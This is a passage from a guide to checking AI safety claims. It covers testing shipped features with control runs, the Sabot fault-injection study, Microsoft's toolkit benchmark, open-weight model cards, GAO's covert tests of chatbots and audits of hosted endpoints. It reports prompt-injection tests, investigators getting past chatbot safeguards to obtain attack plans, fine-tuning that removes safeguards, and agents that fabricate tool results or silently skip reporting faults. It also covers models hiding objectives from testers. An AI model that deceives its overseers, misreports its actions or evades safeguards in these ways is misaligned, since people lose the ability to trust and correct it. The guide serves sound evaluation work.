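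This informal comparison used models that are now about a year old, so it doesn't show which model to use today. Opus 4.5 also wrote the guide's detailed analysis of the blog article, so its perfect score on the article isn't independent. The verdicts on the scan have better support because an OpenClaw maintainer reviewed the scan's findings and called them either accurate but by design, or incorrect or overstated. The article and the scan both alleged software flaws, whereas a safety claim is that the software has a protection, but checking either kind of claim takes much the same work.

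Giving the checker access to the sources seems to help. In the document-writing system that Waites describes, a checking agent that could read all the source material judged 52% of drafts to be fabricated. The system's critic, which judges the quality of the argument, couldn't have caught this because it has no access to the sources. Waites presents the figures as observations of a working system, not as a controlled experiment. All the agents also used the same family of models, so they may miss the same errors.

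How a claim reaches the model may also matter. In a synthetic task in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 adopted a false code in 14 of 24 trials when the code arrived as a tool result, but in none of 22 when the same kind of claim appeared as an earlier statement by the assistant. The task did not involve software reviews, but an AI reviewer that fetches a README with a tool could plausibly give the README's claims too much weight in the same way.

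An AI reviewer can also report problems that don't exist, and these reports can look convincing. OpenClaw had received 1,309 security reports by 30 April 2026 and closed 746 of them as invalid. It doesn't say how many came from AI, but it compares its situation to that of curl, a data transfer program. The curl project ended its bug bounty after a flood of reports that sounded technical and named real functions but contained nothing exploitable.

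False alarms are also hard to measure. *SciCoQA* (2026), a benchmark of mismatches between scientific papers and their code, scores models only on how many known mismatches they find. Any other mismatch a model reports might be a false alarm or a real one that nobody had noticed.

One sensible approach is to treat a model's answer as a lead and confirm it by other means. Zha and colleagues' program queries a model to find which function implements a tool, then accepts the answer only if the source code confirms it. The function must be at the location the model gave, in code that the server can reach, and the surrounding code must link it to the tool. The program records the model's confidence but doesn't use it to decide whether to accept the answer.

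A reviewer can ask for the file and line behind every verdict, then check them in the code. For a claim that an action requires approval, the reviewer needs the line that performs the action and the line that checks for approval first. Some reports fail this check immediately. An automated bug-hunting system reported a login flaw in `src/auth/jwt.ts` to OpenClaw's developers, but centminmod found that the project had no such file.

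## Testing whether a shipped safety feature is on and works

Reading the code can show that a safety feature is missing, but not how often an existing feature will catch anything. It may also be hard to tell from the code which settings a fresh installation has. To find out, the reviewer has to install the release and run it.

### Starting from a clean installation

Suppose Mailhand 1.5.0 has come out with its approval prompt and a scanner that withholds emails containing injected instructions. A test of either feature has five steps:

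1. Install the exact release on a machine that has never had Mailhand on it.
2. Leave every setting alone, apart from those Mailhand needs to start.
3. Confirm that the feature loads.
4. Confirm that it runs when it should.
5. Measure how often it catches planted problems and how often it raises false alarms.

With the wheel already in the `shipped` folder, these commands install it in a new Python environment and record the version of every package that came with it:

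```
python3 -m venv clean
clean/bin/python -m pip install shipped/mailhand-1.5.0-py3-none-any.whl
clean/bin/python -m pip freeze > versions.txt
```

This separates only the Python packages. Mailhand could still read a settings file left in the reviewer's home folder by an earlier version, so a new virtual machine is safer.

A startup log may show that the approval feature has loaded, but the feature could load and never run. To test whether it runs, the reviewer connects Mailhand to a practice mail server that delivers nothing to the outside world, then tells the agent to answer a message. No reply should reach the server until the reviewer approves it. The reviewer should also approve one reply and decline another, because an agent that can't send email at all would pass the first part of the test.

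The evidence should come from the mail server, since an agent's account of its own actions can be wrong. Theory Delta's *Your agent framework choice locks you into undocumented failure modes* (2026) describes a fault in CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents. Agents using non-OpenAI models sometimes made up convincing tool results without running the tool. A reviewer who read only the transcript could credit a safety feature with blocking an action that the agent never attempted.

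One successful test also covers only one way of using the product. According to Theory Delta, the output guardrails in OpenAI's Agents SDK ran only after the model had finished its response, so they couldn't filter text that an application showed to users as the model wrote it. A test that waited for complete responses would have missed this problem. As of April 2026, the maintainers had no plans to change this behavior.

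### Defaults as part of the claim

OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, and so are approvals for running commands, according to OpenClaw's list of things it does not claim. OpenClaw describes the default product as a trusted assistant for a single operator and leaves stronger protection for people to configure.

When the sandbox is off, tools run on the user's own machine (the host), according to the documentation in OpenClaw's npm release 2026.6.9. The list of non-claims is newer. The source was last reviewed for it on 27 August 2026, but that review used a development snapshot, and the list includes advice to check the installed version. Someone who installs OpenClaw in December should therefore confirm the default, which takes a few minutes.

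A reviewer can test this harmlessly by installing the current release, leaving the sandbox settings unchanged and asking the agent to run `touch /tmp/sandbox-test`, which creates an empty file. If the file appears in the host's own `/tmp` folder, the command ran outside a sandbox. The reviewer then deletes the file, sets `agents.defaults.sandbox.mode` to `"all"`, with a working Docker sandbox, and repeats the request. The tool log should now show that the command succeeded, but no file should appear on the host. Without the second run, a missing file could mean that the agent ignored the request.

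Asking for a sandbox doesn't guarantee one either. Openskynet, apparently a modified version of OpenClaw, has a copy of OpenClaw's Docker guide that explains how to request the sandbox during setup. If the setup script can't finish setting up the sandbox, it sets the mode back to off. That avoids leaving a broken configuration, but a user who missed the message might assume the sandbox was on.

Upgrades need a separate test. Version 2.12.0 of the automation tool n8n added protection against server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact addresses it shouldn't. Theory Delta reports that this protection was not on by default after an upgrade. The same page reports that the agent framework Mastra left all tool endpoints open until the developer configured roles, a default more exposed than a buyer might expect.

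A complete claim includes the default and the setting that changes it. For OpenClaw, that could be "Release 2026.6.9 can run tools in a sandbox. Sandboxing is off by default, and setting the mode to `all` turns it on for every session."

### Control runs

A control run is the same test with one thing changed. For Mailhand's scanner, the reviewer could send an email asking the agent to put the word "pineapple" in its summary. If the summary doesn't contain the word, the scanner may have withheld the email, or the model may have read the request and ignored it. Repeating the test with the scanner off shows which is more likely.

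| Run | Scanner | Email | What the run rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | On | Contains the request | |
| Feature removed | Off | Contains the request | The model would have ignored the request anyway |
| Clean input | On | Ordinary | The scanner withholds everything |
| Clean input, feature removed | Off | Ordinary | The agent can't summarise email at all |

The last row matters because an agent that fails at its task can falsely appear safe. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) warn of this in their joint test of agents for data leaks, which covered 12 realistic tasks, such as customer support. For example, an agent that never opens the customer database won't leak it.

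A baseline run with the feature removed helps the reviewer avoid crediting the feature with preventing problems that would never have occurred. *ActPlane* (2026) presents a system that enforces an agent's rules through the operating system. On 361 safety tasks, the system prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviours that occurred without it. Tasks that the agent would have handled safely without the system can't raise that percentage.

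Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* uses three versions of a banking agent that was supposed to verify authorisation before reading or changing sensitive customers' records. The agent had a working check for deposit accounts, but the services for loans, brokerage and client records, which were added later, never called it. A test that tried only deposit accounts would have passed.

The developers fixed a set of 72 prompts before comparing the versions. The original agent broke the rule in 8% of cases, a version with a more defensive prompt broke it in 6%, and a version with a rule enforced in code broke it in 0%. None of the three refused a legitimate request. If the percentages are out of all 72 prompts, the defensive prompt prevented only about two violations, which could easily be due to chance. The test cases were synthetic, and Microsoft presents the results as a demonstration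 of the method.

The program that scores the test also needs a control. *How Agents Fail* describes tests in which an agent reviewed a folder containing planted instructions and credentials. The first scoring program had a 93% false-positive rate, partly because it flagged any secret that appeared in the output of the file-reading tool. The agent had to read the file to do its job, and failed only if it repeated the secret afterwards. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 repeated the credentials, while Sonnet 4.6 recognised the setup as a security evaluation and didn't. Sonnet 4.6's result is better, but it leaves some doubt about what the model would do in a less obvious test.

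### Detection and false-alarm rates

Once the controls work, the reviewer can measure two rates:

detection rate = planted problems caught ÷ problems planted

false-alarm rate = clean items flagged ÷ clean items tested

Suppose Mailhand's scanner withholds 46 of 50 emails with planted requests and 6 of 200 ordinary ones. Its detection rate is 92% and its false-alarm rate is 3%.

The 3% false positive rate may be the more serious problem. If a company receives 10,000 emails a month and ten contain injected instructions, the scanner would catch about nine of them but also withhold about 300 ordinary emails. Only about 3% of the withheld emails would be attacks, so the person checking them may soon start releasing them without looking. The clean emails in the test should therefore resemble the mail users get, including awkward cases such as a newsletter about prompt injection.

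A second test of Microsoft's banking agent, in which it had to resist people who claimed authority they hadn't proved, shows why a detection rate isn't enough. On 120 new cases, a hardened prompt and a separate classifier each cut the observed violations to 0%. The original agent and the agent with the classifier each mishandled 27% of legitimate requests, which already seems high for a bank's support desk, but the agent with the hardened prompt mishandled 47%.

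Unnecessary approval prompts also take up people's time. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that agents using information-flow controls, including Microsoft's FIDES, needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer human approvals than a basic agent without the controls and completed as many tasks. The paper also reports that no attacks succeeded, but it assumed that a person would review and stop any harmful action resulting from an attack, so this result isn't a measured detection rate.

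### What 50 trials without a miss can establish

Suppose Mailhand's developers improve the scanner and the next release catches all 50 planted emails. The observed miss rate is zero, but the true rate could still be about 6%.

To see why, let p be the scanner's true miss rate. The chance of catching one planted email is 1 − p, and the chance of catching n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided that the trials are independent. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time:

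(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 50, this gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. There is also a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small values of p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, if 50 trials produce no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3 ÷ 50, or 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a miss, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. The rule applies only when there are no misses. With one miss in 50 trials, the limit is about 9%.

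The same calculation applies to false alarms. If the scanner flags none of the 200 ordinary emails, its actual false-alarm rate could still be 1.5%, or 150 emails a month for the company above.

The rule works only if the trials are a fair sample of what the feature will face. Fifty rewordings of one email are closer to a single trial than to fifty. If the scanner only compares text with a fixed list, sending the same email 50 times gives no more information than sending it once. If the developers tuned the scanner on the same 50 emails, the perfect score is very weak evidence of how it will handle other emails.

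### Sabot's 900 planted faults

Jeff Otterson's *Sabot* (2026) applies this kind of testing to the checks inside agent pipelines, where several agents or steps work on a task and some review the others. Otterson planted 900 faults in pipelines built with LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, running each framework in a default configuration and in one with guardrails. The six kinds of fault included silently replacing the model with a weaker one.

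For each fault, Otterson scored whether part of the pipeline flagged it ("detected"), whether the pipeline acted on the flag ("reacted"), and whether the final answer was still correct ("recovered"). Fixed rules in a public specification define what counts as a detection, so the main score doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. Otterson published the specification on 22 July 2026, before any scored run, and the first results a day later.

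The median detection rate across the three frameworks was 16.7%. In every configuration, the model most often answered correctly without flagging the fault (51% to 61% of faults). In the traces (step-by-step records of each run), the model often appeared to notice the problem and work around it without telling anyone.

Otterson then changed one instruction. Before giving a verdict, the reviewer had to report every inconsistency it had noticed and quote the conflicting values. With the same tasks and faults, the median rose to 55.0%.

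| Configuration | Detected at first | Correct answer, fault never flagged | Detected with the new instruction | Strict count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, default | 18.0% | 58.0% | 55.1% | 47.8% |
| LangGraph, guardrails | 15.2% | 60.6% | 54.9% | 48.6% |
| CrewAI, default | 18.2% | 56.8% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| CrewAI, guardrails | 21.4% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 52.2% |
| AutoGen, default | 21.0% | 54.3% | 55.6% | 52.8% |
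| AutoGen, guardrails | 4.0% | 51.3% | 73.6% | 55.6% |

The median of the six figures in the first column is 18.1%. The published 16.7% seems to come from combining each framework's two configurations first, which makes LangGraph's figure the median.

In the first round, half of the 150 runs in the table's last row could not register a detection, and the six detections recorded were false. They came from AutoGen making a new plan when a task stalled, which also happened in clean runs. The second round left out 75 runs in this configuration, and the table's 73.6% excludes those replanning events. The new instruction also made tasks stall more often, raising the number of clean runs with replanning from 3 to 18 out of 25.

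#### False alarms and intervals

Otterson also ran the pipelines with no faults planted. In 1.3% to 32.7% of these clean runs, depending on the kind of fault, a reviewer's report still contained text that would have counted as a detection.

These controls changed the conclusion about silent model replacement. Reviewers' reports seemed to detect it in 24.5% of runs, but the corresponding rate in clean runs was 26.0%, so the reports are not evidence that reviewers could tell when the model had changed. The detection rate was 9.8% when counting only the framework's own recorded actions.

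The strict count in the table handles false alarms differently, including a report only if it quotes something that exists because of the planted fault, such as an altered number. This misses reports that describe the fault correctly without quoting such evidence, so Otterson recommends giving both figures and assuming the true value is between them.

Each combination of task, fault and configuration ran five times. To estimate the uncertainty, Otterson resampled the five repetitions with replacement, which allows 126 distinct resamples, and recalculated the results for each one. The interval was 15.6% to 17.8% for the original median and 52.3% to 58.0% for the new median. The increase was 38.3 percentage points, with an interval of 36.4 to 40.6.

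The improvement is too large to be explained by variation between repetitions, but the table isn't a ranking of frameworks, because the differences among the first five configurations were small enough to be noise. Five repetitions are also too few for a simple sign test to reach the usual 5% threshold, since even if all five favour the new instruction, the two-sided probability of that happening by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%.

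#### Reporting without correction

The new instruction made reviewers report more faults, but the pipelines rarely acted on the reports. The share of faults that ended in a correct answer with no detection stayed at 50.0% under the original rules, which don't count the new reports as detections. The share fell to 26.1% when Otterson counted them.

In one published example, a tool returned the number 74.1 where the source had 47.1. The reviewer quoted both numbers and then approved the work. The approval was arguably right, because the reviewer also noted that the answer used a third figure, 41.7, which the source supported. A report can therefore be useful without a correction. In some other cases, the instruction did harm by leading reviewers to say that a fault was absent and then approve the work.

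Otterson calls the original checks "decorative". That fits the reviewing stages, which let most faults pass without comment, but the pipelines as a whole still reached a correct answer in more than half of the cases. These silent recoveries offer limited reassurance about safety, because nobody learns that a tool is returning false data.

#### Recomputing the scores

The traces for all 2,025 runs are in the project's repository. Anyone with Python 3.9 or later can recompute the published scores without a model or an internet connection after the initial download:

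```
git clone --depth 1 REPOSITORY sabot
cd sabot/harness
python3 scripts/score_strict.py --check
python3 scripts/score_uncertainty.py --check
python3 scripts/score_wave2.py --seeds-file ../seeds/wave2.json
```

The first two scripts check the strict counts and the intervals against saved copies. The third rebuilds the second round's results from the traces, and running `git diff` afterwards shows whether anything changed. According to *Sabot*, all 189 scored rows should be identical, and the only difference should be some footnotes Otterson added by hand. The first command fetches the newest commit, so a reviewer checking July's figures should select the release `v0.2.0-wave2`.

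When Otterson recomputed the strict counts, most rows gained one to three detections and the AutoGen row with guardrails lost two. These scripts can only find mistakes in the scoring, though. Checking whether the pipelines would behave the same way again requires running them with the specified framework versions and access to a model.

Sabot has one author, and a separate AI agent within the same project recomputed all 189 rows. All the pipelines used the same model, and a different model might notice more or report less. The faults were mostly about reliability, such as wrong data from a tool, so the 16.7% figure doesn't measure how often these frameworks stop attacks.

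### Tracing the toolkit's fall from 26.67% to 0.00%

In May 2026, the README for Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit* gave a policy violation rate of 26.67% for safety instructions in a prompt and 0.00% for the toolkit. This result has been widely repeated. PolicyLayer's *Microsoft AGT Proved Deterministic Enforcement. Where the Next Problem Starts* called it the cleanest benchmark in agent security that month and argued that it should end the debate over whether deterministic enforcement is worthwhile.

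Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, a blog post from April 2026, attributes the 26.67% to an internal test with 45 adversarial prompts and 15 valid ones, and describes the baseline as relying on the model to follow rules. It refers readers to a file called `BENCHMARKS.md` for the full method. In March, that file covered the toolkit's speed and memory use.

The matching description is in a different file, Microsoft's *Benchmark*, the README for a benchmark folder. It also describes 60 prompts, 45 of which request something prohibited. The baseline allowed 12 of those 45, or 26.67%. The figures are older than Microsoft's blog post might suggest. PyPI's page for *Agent Control Plane*, an earlier package, has the same comparison. The page for *Agent OS*, a package that later became part of the toolkit, presents it as "Real Benchmark Results".

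According to the benchmark's README, however, the baseline "simulates an LLM with a safety prompt". The baseline also took an average of 0.02 milliseconds to respond, while a real language model usually takes at least a few hundred. The 26.67% is therefore most likely the failure rate of a short program imitating a model. The figure isn't evidence of how often models break rules in a prompt, unless Microsoft repeated the test with a real model and happened to get 12 violations again.

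The README also lists target violation rates of 0% for the toolkit and more than 5% for the baseline. Because the baseline was simulated, the developers controlled both sides of the comparison.

The 0.00% has better support, but it comes from a narrow test. The governed agent could only run read-only database queries and read files in one folder. Its rules blocked all 45 prohibited requests and allowed all 15 valid ones, which is a reasonable test of whether the rules work as written. But the average response time was again 0.02 milliseconds, almost certainly too fast for the test to have included a model choosing its own actions.

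By the rule of three, zero violations in 45 trials is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 6.7%, and zero false alarms in 15 trials with a false-alarm rate of up to 20%. The rates in practice could exceed even these limits, because the developers wrote the prompts themselves and didn't sample them from real use. But a fixed rule that blocks a particular command should block it every time, so testing different requests, particularly unusual but legitimate ones, would be more useful than repeating these prompts.

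According to the README, the test prompts are in `red_team_dataset.py`, with a second copy listed on Hugging Face, and `benchmark.py` runs the comparison. A reviewer with the repository should therefore be able to rerun the simulated baseline. The README doesn't name a language model for this baseline, so there is no real-model baseline to repeat. The source distribution for Agent OS 1.1.0 is 16.4 MB and the wheel is only 16 kB, so someone who installed the wheel probably didn't receive the benchmark.

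By June 2026, citations to published research on attacks against real models had replaced the comparison in the toolkit's README, according to the copy in Gitpedia's *Agent governance toolkit* (2026). Microsoft's *NIST RFI*, which compares the toolkit with questions from the US standards agency, also acknowledges that "empirical attack studies are limited".

A fairer test would give the same 60 requests to a named model with working tools, once with the toolkit and once without, and publish the traces. Microsoft's banking test, which ran its comparison on a live agent, is much closer to this. Its code-enforced rule used Agent Control Specification, which also underlies the toolkit's policy checks, and the violation rate fell from 8% to 0%.

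## Released models and hosted services

In the cases covered so far, the reviewer could read code to check whether a safety feature exists. But a language model consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can find a line in them that makes the model refuse to write a phishing email. The reviewer can at least examine the files of a downloadable model, but can see only the answers from a hosted service.

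### Checking a downloadable model

Suppose Mailhand's developers also release Mailhand-8B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that drafts replies. Its model card, the document that describes the model and its testing, makes five claims:

| Claim | Where to look | What the check can settle |
|---|---|---|
| "We tested these weights" | Hashes of the weight files | Whether the download matches the tested copy, if the developers published that copy's hash |
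| "The default system prompt forbids sharing passwords" | Chat template and configuration files | Whether the prompt is there and when the model receives it |
| "Includes an output filter" | File list and example code | Whether the filter is in the download and whether anything calls it |
| "Trained to refuse phishing requests" | Behavioural tests | How often the model refuses the requests tested |
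| "Trained on data with malware removed" | The developers' data and records | Almost nothing from the files alone |

Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, keep the files in a repository with commits. As with a package, the reviewer should download one exact commit and record the hashes:

```
hf download MAKER/mailhand-8b --revision COMMIT --local-dir model
openssl dgst -sha256 model/*.safetensors
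```

The chat template, usually stored in `chat_template.jinja` or inside `tokenizer_config.json`, is a short program that turns a conversation into the single block of text the model reads. It may also insert a default system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. Many templates do this only when the application supplies no system prompt. If Mailhand-8B's template works that way, the rule about passwords disappears when a developer supplies a different prompt, so the reviewer should run the template both with and without a supplied system prompt.

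Another file, `generation_config.json`, often holds default settings such as the temperature, which controls how varied the model's wording is. These settings can change how often a model refuses, so a tester needs to record them even though they aren't safety features. Other people publish converted copies of popular models, such as compressed ones that run on a laptop. A converted copy can have a different template, and findings about the original may not apply to it.

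An output filter is a separate program or model that isn't part of the weights. Developers can include one in the download, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with the model can trivially disable it. A statement that Mailhand-8B blocks harmful output could therefore be true of the version on the developers' own website but false of the version people download.

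The effects of refusal training are stored in a model's weights, and downloaded weights don't change, so others can repeat a test on the same model. The result applies only to the model as released, though. Users can fine-tune an open-weight model, or train it further on their own data, and people have published thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make removing them difficult. A claim that a model resists tampering needs its own test, in which someone tries to remove the safeguards and reports how much data and computing that took.

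Claims about training data are the hardest to check, because a model's weights don't list the documents it was trained on. A reviewer could ask Mailhand-8B about malware, but a poor answer might mean that the developers filtered the data, that the model is weak at programming, or that it can answer but has learned not to. Even if the developers did filter the data, the filtering may not have worked. Casper and colleagues cite some studies in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, and another that found one implementation ineffective when applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss. They add that comparisons are difficult because model cards often omit how much data the developers filtered or how much computing power the filtering used.

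### The tested checkpoint and the released one

Developers save many checkpoints (versions of the weights) and often keep improving a model while others test it. OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1 is an early example of a company disclosing that some safety tests used a different version from the one released. Outside testers and OpenAI's own evaluators of severe risks used a near-final checkpoint, while several other safety tests used the version released on 5 December. OpenAI described the changes after the near-final checkpoint as small improvements in following instructions and formats, and judged that the earlier results still applied. On 17 December it launched an improved o1, which the card didn't cover.

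OpenAI's judgment may well have been right, but outsiders couldn't compare the checkpoints. Later training can also change a model's behaviour in ways that matter. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluation found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI then went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because no one can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

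The o1 card also reported results before and after mitigations. A pre-mitigation model is one that doesn't refuse requests, so testing it gives an idea of the harm it could help with if someone got past the safeguards. Testing the post-mitigation model shows how well the safeguards hold. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that either result can mislead without the other, and set out four combinations:

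| Dangerous capabilities before mitigations | Refusals after mitigations | What they conclude |
|---|---|---|
| None found | Strong | Probably safe as a hosted service or as open weights |
| None found | Weak | May be safe now, but a more capable successor needs better safeguards |
| Found | Strong | May be safe as a restricted service, but not as open weights |
| Found | Weak | Needs stronger safeguards before any deployment |

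*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter article by the same researchers, describes a rough substitute for testing pre-mitigation models, which they did not have. GPT-4o and o1 each correctly answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions that were related to dangerous knowledge but harmless enough not to trigger refusals. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with 50% and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but answered only 45% of the original questions correctly. o1 would therefore have looked like GPT-4o in a report on knowledge alone and like Gemini in a report on refusals alone. All three models are now old, and the researchers offered the exercise as an illustration.

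A survey of company reports found that claims to have tested models before safety mitigations were unreliable. Meta described some cybersecurity tests of Llama 3.1 as "without guardrails", yet the models still refused some requests. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without defining how rarely they refused, and published no matching post-mitigation results. Google reported results only for the post-mitigation version of Gemini 1.5. OpenAI's o1 system card was the most complete report in the survey.

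By early 2025, the second draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI had called for comparing a model's risk with and without safety mitigations, a step towards making the comparison routine. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which examined twelve companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks, found that the companies tended to promise to develop mitigations and seldom specified them in advance. This makes it hard for an outsider to know which mitigations the comparison should include.

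For Mailhand-8B, a usable report would identify the checkpoint by its hash and give three refusal rates on the same requests: before refusal training, after it, and after it with the output filter on. Someone who downloads the model without the filter could then find the second rate, which applies to them.

### Testing through the public product

Anyone can test a closed service such as ChatGPT by using it as a customer would. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini this way. It reported the results in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, dated 16 October 2026 and released to the public on 18 November.

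GAO chose the four platforms based on usage statistics. After talking with experts, it chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labeled each platform with a letter so that readers couldn't match results to companies. Investigators then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were viable.

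| What GAO examined | Result |
|---|---|
| Produced information that could help someone carry out an attack | 4 of 4 |
| Safeguards responded, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending an account | 4 of 4 |
| Investigators got past the safeguards | 4 of 4 |
| Time needed | Less than 12 hours on each platform |

GAO noted that the information wasn't new, but the platforms had combined it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

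The second row shows that all four platforms had safeguards turned on, and that these detected at least some of what was happening. A reviewer who stopped testing after seeing one dangerous request refused would have recorded a pass for every platform.

According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), investigators ran the test once on each platform. One success is enough to disprove a claim that safeguards reliably stop a determined user, but it gives very little idea of how often they fail. Even if all four platforms had the same failure rate, four successes in four attempts would be compatible with a rate as low as about 47%. The published results also can't be used to rank the platforms, because GAO withheld which platform produced what, along with details of the models. GAO had a good reason, since those details could help someone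 repeat the attacks, but outsiders can't repeat the test without them.

The companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring, which is plausible after half a year. The findings describe the services as they were in spring 2026, so a buyer deciding in December would need a newer test.

### Checking which model an endpoint serves

Many companies sell access to open-weight models through an endpoint, an internet address that programs send requests to. A customer might read a safety evaluation of one model, pay for that model by name, and receive answers from a cheaper one. The evaluation would then not be reliable evidence about the service.

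*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses a hypothesis test to check whether an endpoint behaves just like a reference copy of the named model. The tester starts by assuming that it does, then looks for evidence against that assumption. A dishonest provider can make a swap harder to detect by substituting another model for only some requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), replacing 20% of responses reduced one established test to roughly chance performance.

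Honest providers cause trouble too, because they serve the same model with different temperatures, default prompts and other settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed to tolerate such differences. The tester sends about 200 prompts, then feeds each returned response through a local copy of the named model to see how surprising that model finds it. The score for one response is:

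z(T) = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) ÷ √(Σσₜ²)

The sums run over the response's tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The surprisal sₜ is higher when the local model gave a token a lower probability. Hₜ is the expected surprisal at that point, σₜ² is the variance of the surprisal, and T is the temperature. A score near 0 is typical of the named model, and a score above 3 is very unusual for it.

An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together. The tester therefore picks the single temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, then counts the responses that still score above 3. To set a limit for this count, the tester generates honest responses locally under 16 to 19 configurations. For each configuration, the tester finds the count that honest batches exceed no more than 5% of the time. The limit is the highest of these counts.

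On 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. To measure detection, the company mixed responses from other models into those of the named one. With requests like an ordinary user's, the test detected these substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B at the following rates:

| Substitute | 5% of responses replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
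| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from another provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are the same older model from two companies. At 10% replacement, the test usually caught one but never the other, and doubling the number of requests to 400 didn't help. A pass is therefore fairly good evidence against substitution by a model from another family, but much weaker evidence against substitution by the previous release of the same model. Missing an older release could matter a great deal for safety, because releases with similar writing may differ in their refusals.

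The test costs under $0.16 and takes a few minutes of computing, so it is practical to run often. But it requires the named model's weights, so an outsider can't use it on a closed model. It also allows for a default system prompt as legitimate variation. That makes sense for catching a swapped model, but a provider could remove a system prompt containing safety rules and still pass. The test doesn't check for a missing output filter.

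### Changes after the test

A hosted model can also change after an evaluation while keeping the same name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes an inexpensive way to monitor for such changes. Some endpoints return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens with each token they generate. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour, requested one token back and recorded the log probabilities.

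The numbers vary a little even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages from two periods:

S = (1 ÷ n) × Σ|āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in each period, and n is the number of tokens. In laboratory tests the method could detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives.

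The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers over several months, most of them for only part of that time. They flagged a change only when S was both large and far above that endpoint's usual level, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. That count partly reflects which endpoints were monitored, but the rate of change also differed. The providers with those 34 changes, together with two similar providers that had none, averaged about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year over 31.5 years of combined monitoring. The rate at xAI, OpenAI and Azure was about 0.3.

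None of these changes is a confirmed safety failure. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and one of the changes was probably only a change in how the endpoint displayed tokens. When the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it made changes regularly. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities.

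Some silent changes affect safety directly. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of the chatbot Grok on X. Testing the weights would not have detected any of these changes. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) suggests that customers write down how the model may behave, group tests by type of risk, and block any update that falls below a set standard. A customer can block an update only if the provider keeps the old version available. Otherwise, the best option may be to run a lightweight hourly check on the endpoint and repeat the safety tests whenever something seems to have changed. The hourly check could miss a change to a separate output filter, so the safety tests are also worth repeating on a schedule.

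### The audit gap

All of these methods judge a service by its outputs. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that outputs alone can't support some of the claims that laws and policies now rely on, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same record as a model that never had one. If the model hides it well enough, more tests of the same kind won't distinguish the two.

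They define the audit gap as "the divergence between required and achievable verification access". To measure it, they use a scale with five levels of access:

1. Observing behaviour
2. Reading documentation as well
3. Limited access to the model's internals
4. Full access to the weights
5. Access embedded in the state

For each law or policy, the paper compares the level of access that the evidence seems to assume with the level that independent evaluators routinely get. In none of the seven examples in its main table did evaluators have enough access for all the claims. Singapore's AI Verify came closest, because many of its claims concern specific things that a tester can observe. California's SB 53 had one of the widest gaps. It relies on disclosure, whereas its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, would have required third parties to determine safety.

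They also introduce the term fragile assurance for a safety claim that an independent party can't reproducibly check, or that goes beyond its evidence. Such a claim may still be true. "No hidden objectives" is a fragile claim, but "refused 96 of these 100 requests" isn't if someone else can run the same requests on the same model.

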